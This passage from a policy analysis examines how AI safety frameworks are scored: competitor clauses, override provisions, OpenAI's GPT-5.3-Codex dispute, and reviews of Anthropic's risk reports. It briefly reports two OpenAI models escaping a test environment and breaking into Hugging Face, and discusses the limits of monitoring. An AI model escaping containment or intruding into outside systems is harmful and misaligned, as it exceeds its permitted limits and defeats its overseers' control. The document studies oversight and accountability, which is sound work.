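Developers can also leave themselves a way out in wording that looks firm, most clearly in competitor clauses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. A hedge count would include the clause's one "could" and give it the same weight as any other, although the clause can loosen every safeguard in a whole area of risk.

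OpenAI's clause is easier to check than Google DeepMind's, because outsiders would at least know when OpenAI had used it. A search for the word "competitor" wouldn't distinguish the two clauses. It would also flag a clause in RSP 3.0 that works in the opposite direction, in which Anthropic commits to making a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

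Stelling and colleagues warn that competitor clauses could weaken standards collectively, since each company that relaxes its safeguards lowers the baseline for the others. They also give the Frontier Model Forum's argument for these clauses, which is that a company with fixed thresholds could fall behind rivals that take fewer precautions. The Forum is an industry body. Such a clause may be sensible, but it clearly lets the company escape a promise.

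A scorer has to look for a term's definition before deciding whether the term is vague. Word lists may flag "severe" wherever it occurs, but OpenAI defines "severe harm" in a footnote, with figures for deaths and economic damage. Anthropic recommends in RSP 3.0 that developers make a "strong argument" that their models are safe, but gives no fixed test of what makes an argument strong. It acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment.

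Leadership overrides are even harder to detect because they can be specific, and a framework can get high marks for describing both a safeguard and who can set it aside. OpenAI writes that its leadership "can approve or reject" the recommendations of the Safety Advisory Group. The sentence names who decides and what they can do, and the board can reverse the decision. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for having the advisory group and 90% for the board's oversight. The override affected a third criterion, whether anyone can challenge management, on which OpenAI scored 50%.

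To find these escapes, a coder should search the whole framework for anything that could cancel a commitment, and record it beside that commitment. A coder who read only the main text would miss the large exception to Anthropic's old pause promise, which was in the footnotes.

### One condition or two: the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, its first model to get that label, but allegedly had not put in place the safeguards its framework required at that level. They disagreed about whether OpenAI's promise to apply those safeguards had one condition or two.

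The Preparedness Framework sets out OpenAI's duties in a table, with one column for the risk at each threshold and another for the safeguards. For models with High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before "large-scale internal deployment", and states no other condition. According to the risk column, High cyber capability could let a model get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

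OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

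The literal wording favours the Midas Project, because the second condition is missing from the column that states the requirement. OpenAI's reading is still arguable, because the safeguards are meant to address the risk in the neighbouring column, and part of that risk depends on autonomy. Another table in the framework doesn't resolve the question. In that table's row on long-range autonomy, OpenAI requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capability in any area, which could mean every such model or only those that are also autonomous.

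Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, outsiders would struggle to check the second condition. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it has no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. It also reports there that a US government testing body saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over "tens of hours of analysis". OpenAI writes that its monitoring of internal use would be inadequate for the kind of safeguards report at issue.

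None of this establishes a violation, and the California Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. But the wording failed a basic test of specificity, since outsiders could not tell in advance what OpenAI had to do. The company published its interpretation on the day it released the model.

Word counts would not have revealed the problem, because the requirement contains no hedges or numbers. SaferAI had rewarded the wording that later caused the trouble, giving OpenAI the highest score of any company for covering known risks (63%) partly because OpenAI divided autonomy into subcategories such as long-range autonomy.

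Commitment coding is more likely to detect lawyered vagueness. One coder would probably write "High cyber capability" in the trigger field, and another "High cyber capability and long-range autonomy". Coders should record this disagreement before they discuss it, because it is evidence that the commitment is vague. Usually they treat such disagreements as errors to resolve.

A second dispute followed in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Several experts argued that the models had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold, at which OpenAI promises to "halt further development". Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI did not answer questions about whether they had reached it.

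The first route to that threshold requires a model to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met the threshold on a plain reading, but he acknowledged that "all severity levels" left room for dispute. The second route, which doesn't include that phrase, requires a model to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target after receiving only a general goal. To deny that the models met this condition, OpenAI would have to argue about words such as "novel" and "hardened".

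The promise to halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, so OpenAI could in principle end the halt by writing those safeguards down. A separate passage requires sufficient safeguards during development of any Critical system, but OpenAI judges whether they are sufficient.

OpenAI had also left itself room to change the promise before it applied, writing in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might meet the Critical cyber threshold. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

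The rewrite could make the rules stricter or clearer, and OpenAI had already promised in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card to clarify its wording on internal use. But a company that can amend a threshold as a model approaches it isn't firmly bound by that threshold. The only hint in the 2025 text that OpenAI could amend its thresholds is the phrase "we expect to further update", which few word lists would catch.

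### When a hedge is honest

The tools also raise false alarms. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI writes that it has no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold, but "cannot rule out the possibility that it may be capable enough". A hedge count would penalize this sentence, even though OpenAI gave the uncertainty as its reason for applying extra safeguards against misuse. If OpenAI had written confidently that the model was below the threshold, the system card would have had a lower hedge rate, but users would have had less protection.

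Anthropic's caution in RSP 3.0 may be equally honest. The company says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It had previously tried to set out safeguards well in advance and concluded that this was too rigid. A company that invented a precise test it didn't believe in would score better on specificity but give the public worse information. Staff may also work to meet the letter of a badly chosen rule while neglecting a more serious danger.

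Some deletions have similar explanations. Google DeepMind may have dropped its cyber benchmarks because they no longer measured anything useful, and it may have dropped the names of its councils because it had reorganised them. Stelling and colleagues note that some revisions may correct poorly calibrated commitments, or may change only what a company discloses and not what it does. They add that outsiders can't easily tell such corrections from a retreat when the company gives no reasons. Anthropic gave reasons for version 3.0, so its critics could dispute those reasons.

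### What evidence of motive would look like

Text can show that a developer has left itself a way out of a commitment, but not that a lawyer put it there or that the purpose was to avoid liability. A company might choose "may" over "will" because of legal advice, scientific doubt, a wish to keep up with rivals or fear of embarrassment, and the word would be the same in every case.

The subject of a hedge can help show whether the vagueness is deliberate. Scientific uncertainty is a good reason to be vague about how much a model could help someone build a weapon, but a poor reason for xAI to change a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" into "we may notify", because xAI controls whether it makes the call. This change is the strongest sign in the four revisions of a company deliberately avoiding a commitment, but it doesn't indicate that a lawyer was behind it. xAI might have wanted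 to avoid reporting false alarms, for example.

Timing is another clue. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had cyber abilities that exceeded thresholds in the company's draft framework. The final framework, published the following month, did not contain those thresholds. xAI appears to have removed limits its model had already passed, which would suggest a commercial motive as much as a legal one. Both xAI's revision and Anthropic's first one came before California enacted SB 53, so neither company was responding to penalties already in law, although either could have expected regulation.

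Companies sometimes state their motives. When Anthropic announced its October 2024 revision of the RSP, it disclosed several small failures to follow the first version, including one set of evaluations completed three days late. One lesson it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility. This is direct evidence that Anthropic loosened its wording partly to make the policy easier to comply with, but not that it was concerned about lawsuits.

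A footnote in RSP 3.0 is more obviously legal. In it, Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and not as any statute defines it, and that it deals with the definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. Whoever wrote this had those laws in mind, but the footnote makes the policy's scope clearer, which shows that legal drafting isn't always vague.

Direct proof of lawyered vagueness would have to come from inside a company. The best evidence would be drafts from before and after legal review, with a comment explaining the change. For example, a lawyer might have replaced a safety team's "within 30 days" with "in a timely manner" and explained in a comment that this reduced the risk of a penalty. Emails, minutes or testimony from former staff could also show the motive. The lawsuit that California's Attorney General filed against OpenAI in November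 2026 might make some of this material public, but attorney-client privilege protects much of the most relevant evidence.

Researchers without access to internal documents could compare a company's legally binding framework with its voluntary one, before and after a law takes effect. They should decide in advance which promises would be easiest for a regulator to enforce, such as deadlines and duties to notify. If those promises became vaguer only in the binding text, while equally difficult technical passages stayed the same, legal caution would be the most plausible explanation. If both texts became vaguer, competition or scientific doubt would be more likely.

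## Whether developers can raise their scores without committing to more

Google DeepMind loosened several commitments and kept the same overall score from SaferAI. A score can also rise while the commitments stay the same. SaferAI publishes its criteria and suggests improvements, which helps companies that want to manage risk better, but also companies that only want a better rating. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public assessment may encourage "strong commitments made primarily for reputational benefit".

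A developer can raise its score without committing to more in at least five ways. It can mention every item on the checklist, add detail where doing so demands little of it, set precise thresholds too high to matter, replace the words that text-analysis software counts, or make promises it won't keep. The evidence that AI developers do any of these deliberately is circumstantial, but the scoring rules allow all five.

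### Mentioning every item on the checklist

A framework that barely acknowledged each of SaferAI's 65 criteria would score 10% overall, level with Naver and above Cohere. A framework with sparse details on every criterion would score 25% and rank third, one point ahead of G42, even if it contained no promise that an outsider could check.

Some real sentences earned credit in a similar way. xAI wrote that it "seriously considers safety and security", which helped it score 50% for the tone its leaders set. Meta scored 10% on expressing its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, for saying it hoped that publishing its approach would encourage research on quantifying risks. Each of these criteria carries little weight, and nothing suggests that either company was writing to raise its SaferAI score, but a company that did so could collect many such points.

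This kind of gaming would show up as many scores of 10% and 25% and few above 50%. From one version of a document to the next, more criteria would score above zero, but a coder would find the same number of commitments.

A developer may mention something new for reasons unrelated to a scorecard, though. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a rating of how much AI companies disclose, notes that Google DeepMind's framework now covers harmful manipulation, which the EU Code of Practice lists as a systemic risk. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind credit for covering that risk, but the company probably added it with the regulator in mind.

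### Adding detail where it costs little

Amazon scored 74% for security measures, the highest of the twelve companies, by describing them in detail, down to the certification level of the service that manages its encryption keys. It also describes how it decides whether its measures are sufficient. It scored 50% for proving that they are, the highest score on that criterion, because it verifies some of them with formal mathematical methods.

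Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, so it probably already had most of this security in place, along with documents describing it for customers. Writing it into a safety framework would have taken little work. The security is still real, and a reader learns more from Amazon's three pages on it than from xAI's statement that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", which scored 0%.

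The detail also did little to raise Amazon's overall score, which is 18%, the median, because the security measures are only one part of one dimension. A company would need to add such detail on many subjects to raise its score much without committing to more. A company may be doing this if it describes at length what it already does but writes little about what it would have to start or stop doing.

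### Setting precise thresholds too high to matter

SaferAI's method is the most vulnerable to companies raising their scores without committing to more, and its researchers say so. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well for defining capability thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It could also get credit for promising an external audit, then choose auditors who lack the expertise or independence to do it properly.

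The five criteria that require figures carry about 8.6% of the overall score. If a company moved from 10% to 75% on all five by choosing numbers that no model would reach, it would gain:

0.65 × 8.6 = 5.6 points.

That would lift a company from the median of 18% to about 24%, level with G42.

SaferAI's scorers sometimes guard against this. For example, they marked Meta down because its pause commitment has a narrow trigger. But they gave Meta 75% for its plan to add newly discovered risks to its assessments, even though they noted a gap in it. The process starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from end to end, so they said it could miss harmful abilities below that level.

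### Replacing the words that software counts

A developer that changes "We may pause development" to "We will consider pausing development" lowers its hedge rate and improves its modal ratio without committing to anything more. Changing the original to "If necessary, we will pause development" has the same effect, unless the scorer counts "if necessary" as a hedge.

The best evidence that companies respond to this kind of measurement comes from finance. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) studied 359,819 annual and quarterly reports that American companies filed between 2003 and 2016. They used the regulator's download logs to estimate how many of each filing's downloads were by machines. They counted a download as a machine's if it came from a known web crawler or from an internet address that had fetched more than 50 companies' filings that day.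 Machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary.

Loughran and McDonald published their word lists in 2011, and companies could not have known before then which words the lists would contain. Cao and colleagues therefore tested whether companies with many machine readers changed their wording more after 2011 than companies with few. They used the older Harvard list of negative words as a control, since a company that simply had better news to report should use fewer negative words from both lists.

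The table gives the results from comparing each company with itself over time. Each figure is the extra change in a word group's share of the text after 2011 for a one-unit increase in the measure of machine downloads.

| Word group | Extra change after 2011 |
|---|---|
| Negative words, Loughran and McDonald | −0.050 |
| Negative words, Harvard | +0.029 |
| Litigious words, such as "claimant" | −0.057 |
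| Uncertainty words | −0.021 |
| Weak modals | −0.034 |
| Strong modals | −0.007 |

All six figures are statistically significant, but they are better for comparing the groups than for judging how many words a typical company changed. The most telling comparison is between the first two rows. Companies with more machine readers cut the negative words on the new list and used slightly more of those on the old one, as one would expect if they were avoiding the words on a particular list.

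The modal words are more relevant to safety frameworks. Companies cut weak modals about three times as much as strong ones, relative to how common each group was in Loughran and McDonald's sample, so a score based on the ratio between the two would have improved. But a company trying to write more firmly would have used more strong modals, and these companies used fewer. Loughran and McDonald had linked both groups to bad outcomes, so avoiding both makes sense if a company wants to score well with an algorithm, but very little sense as a way to write clearly.

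The study is limited because companies with many machine readers differ from others in many ways. They already used fewer weak modals before 2011, so the new lists can explain only the additional drop. AI developers also face different incentives, because an algorithm can trade a company's shares seconds after a filing appears, whereas a scorecard comes out once or twice a year. But a safety framework is short enough for one employee to review every "may" in it in an afternoon.

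Using a language model instead of a word list probably won't stop developers from raising their scores without committing to more. In the published version of the study, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) added a second event, the 2018 release of the language model BERT, which also supported the conclusion that companies were adapting to machine readers. A developer could go further today by running its draft through the scorer's published prompt and editing until the labels improved. A much better score from the scorer's usual model than from human coders or a model the developer did not expect would be a sign of such editing.

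### Promising what will not be done

A company can easily publish an ambitious promise if it doesn't intend to keep it. Companies outside the five leading developers hold the top score on 24 of the 65 criteria, and Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because they face less pressure to follow through.

The number of top scores held by companies outside the leading five is weak evidence for this. If all twelve companies were equally likely to have the top score on a criterion, those seven would have it on about 38 of the 65 criteria, but they have it on fewer. Their median overall score is 16%, compared with 21% for the leading five, so they don't write more ambitious frameworks in general. Some of them may still find particular promises easy to make. Naver, for example, scores 90% for giving its board or risk committee the final decision, but it may never build a model dangerous enough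 to require that decision.

G42 ranks third with a framework that SaferAI helped to write. It scores 90% on four criteria: describing the security its models need at each level, having a management committee on risk, commissioning external audits, and sharing information with peers and government. It is the only one of the twelve developers with a dedicated management committee on risk.

G42 may have learned from SaferAI which practices SaferAI rewards. Its risk management could still have improved, because SaferAI presumably recommends the practices it scores, and a risk committee and an annual audit improve a company's risk management whatever its reasons for adopting them. G42's total of 24% also suggests that it wasn't only trying to score well, since a company with that aim, and with help from the people who wrote the checklist, could surely have scored higher. G42 has promised annual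 external audits of its compliance with the framework, so evidence that those audits took place, along with their results, would be more useful than any further analysis of the text.

### What happened when a rating changed its questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers a rough test of whether AI companies adapt to a rating. Its first two editions, in October 2023 and May 2024, used the same 100 indicators, so companies knew the criteria in advance the second time. The average score rose from 37 to 58. In the third edition, only nine indicators stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. The average fell to 41.

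Wan and colleagues report that in 2024 companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, mostly in reports they wrote for the index. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) attributes the improvement to the index and other interventions. Some of the new disclosures were easy to make, such as statements by several companies that they had not used human labour to create training data. Some points also required very little: under the old rules, a company could satisfy an indicator on capabilities by describing its model as capable of "text generation". The 2025 edition requires a list of the capabilities that the company specifically optimised.

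The fall in 2025 could mean that companies had learned the old test without becoming more open, but other explanations also fit. The new indicators were stricter. The index scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Only seven companies submitted reports, down from 14, and companies that write their own reports score considerably higher. In some cases, companies also became less open. For example, in 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

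Individual companies' scores are more informative than the average. AI21 Labs' improvement seems to have been mostly real, rather than the result of preparation for specific questions. Its score rose from 25 to 75 between the first two editions, and it still scored 66 on a mostly new set of questions. Mistral lost 37 points, more than two-thirds of its score, but it had also stopped submitting a report, so its drop is impossible to interpret without knowing how much the missing report mattered.

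When a developer discloses something to get a point on a transparency index, the information still becomes public, so trying to raise the score partly achieves the index's purpose. Safety frameworks are different, because mentioning a safeguard to get a point from SaferAI doesn't put the safeguard in place.

### What legal penalties change

The strongest reason to expect gaming to stay limited is that some laws now penalise a developer for breaching its own framework, so a developer that adds a specific promise to improve its score can be penalised for breaking it. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may create liability, and regard this as the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. Research in finance offers some support. In the abstract of their published article, Cao and colleagues report that companies adjusted their tone for machine readers more when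 they faced a lower risk of litigation, so legal exposure seems to restrain at least some writing for effect.

However, a penalty deters only promises that a company can break, and most of the five routes avoid making any.

| Route | Would the law deter it? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning every item | Hardly. A bare mention creates almost no duty. | More criteria above zero, but no more coded commitments |
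| Adding cheap detail | Hardly. The company already does what it describes. | Depth that varies widely between subjects |
| Thresholds set too high | No. The duty never begins. | Applying the threshold to past models |
| Replacing counted words | Hardly. "Will consider" is almost impossible to breach. | A lower hedge rate with the same coded commitments |
| Promises it won't keep | Yes, if somebody finds out. | Evidence of conduct |

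The law therefore discourages empty promises but leaves open the other ways of raising a score without committing to more. It may even make them more attractive, because liability gives a company a reason to avoid firm promises while scorecards give it a reason to look thorough. A company could satisfy both by covering many topics, describing its existing practice in detail and taking on few duties it could breach. Under these laws, a high score on a single criterion that requires a definite, checkable action should become more believable, but a high overall score will not necessarily do so.

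A company can also put its more ambitious promises in a voluntary document, which scorers may prefer to rate, and its enforceable ones in a thinner text. Nathan Calvin of Encode has criticised Anthropic for something close to this. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Calvin called the company's compliance framework a weaker alternative to the RSP, with no binding provisions on the internal use of its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

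### Four defences

The easiest defence is to compare versions of a company's framework. A scorer can check whether the edits follow the improvements SaferAI suggested, and whether they add duties or only vocabulary. This doesn't work for a company's first framework, which has no earlier version. It also can't show motive, since SaferAI hopes companies will adopt the improvements it suggests.

Unannounced criteria would make it harder for companies to tailor their documents to the scorecard. Suppose a scorer publishes 50 criteria and holds back 15 until after scoring. If a company's new framework gains 12 points on the published criteria and two on the others, while its rivals' gains are about equal across the two sets, the company has probably tailored its framework to the published list. This inference requires the held-back criteria to be about as difficult as the published ones. However,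 companies can't learn from criteria they haven't seen, and one with a poor score could fairly complain that nobody had told it what to do. Replacing most of the list at once, as the Transparency Index did, sacrifices comparison over time. Rotating a small share of the criteria in each edition would preserve most of that comparison.

Giving stringency its own score addresses thresholds that are too high. One test is to apply a new threshold to the developer's past models. If it would not have flagged a model that the developer considered dangerous enough for extra safeguards, the threshold is looser than the developer's own judgement. This test works for thresholds near current abilities, but it can't show whether a threshold for catastrophic abilities is too high, because no past model should have reached it. Stelling and colleagues think assessing quality properly would require internal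 documents and data on whether safeguards work.

Comparing words with conduct is the only one of the four checks that can expose a broken promise, and it is also the most difficult. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for eight commitments that 16 companies had made to the US government since 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each quoted from the original text, and gave a company a point for each indicator if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 to show that it had kept the promise.

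The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Protection of model weights scored lowest, averaging 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it, so the other five averaged about 54%. Low scores don't prove that companies broke their commitments, because most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private.

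Vague wording made the check harder. For example, companies had committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and Wang and colleagues had to decide what would count as doing so. They recommend that future commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Because they used only what companies published about themselves, a company could raise its score by publishing a favourable account of its conduct.

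Outside reviewers with access to private material can assess a developer's claims more thoroughly. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which used the internal version of the report to assess Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

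A scorer with only the public report could not have reached that view. Even so, the check was modest. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight", and it relied entirely on a document Anthropic wrote. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it redacted nothing.

METR has also tested whether the reasoning in these reports is sound. Anthropic would get credit on a checklist for publishing its February 2026 risk report, but in its original review of the section on automated research, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. By November, METR had much wider access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those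 models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is close to an ideal test of a conditional commitment because METR assessed whether the condition had been met.

A specificity score needs to be accompanied by a comparison of document versions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy since the previous report. Anyone judging whether a model crossed the threshold therefore has to establish which version applied at the time.

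Giving reviewers wider access did not let the public see more of the evidence. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. The reviewers could share their main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Scorers who rely on such a review should record who paid for it, what the reviewers saw, and who could remove text.
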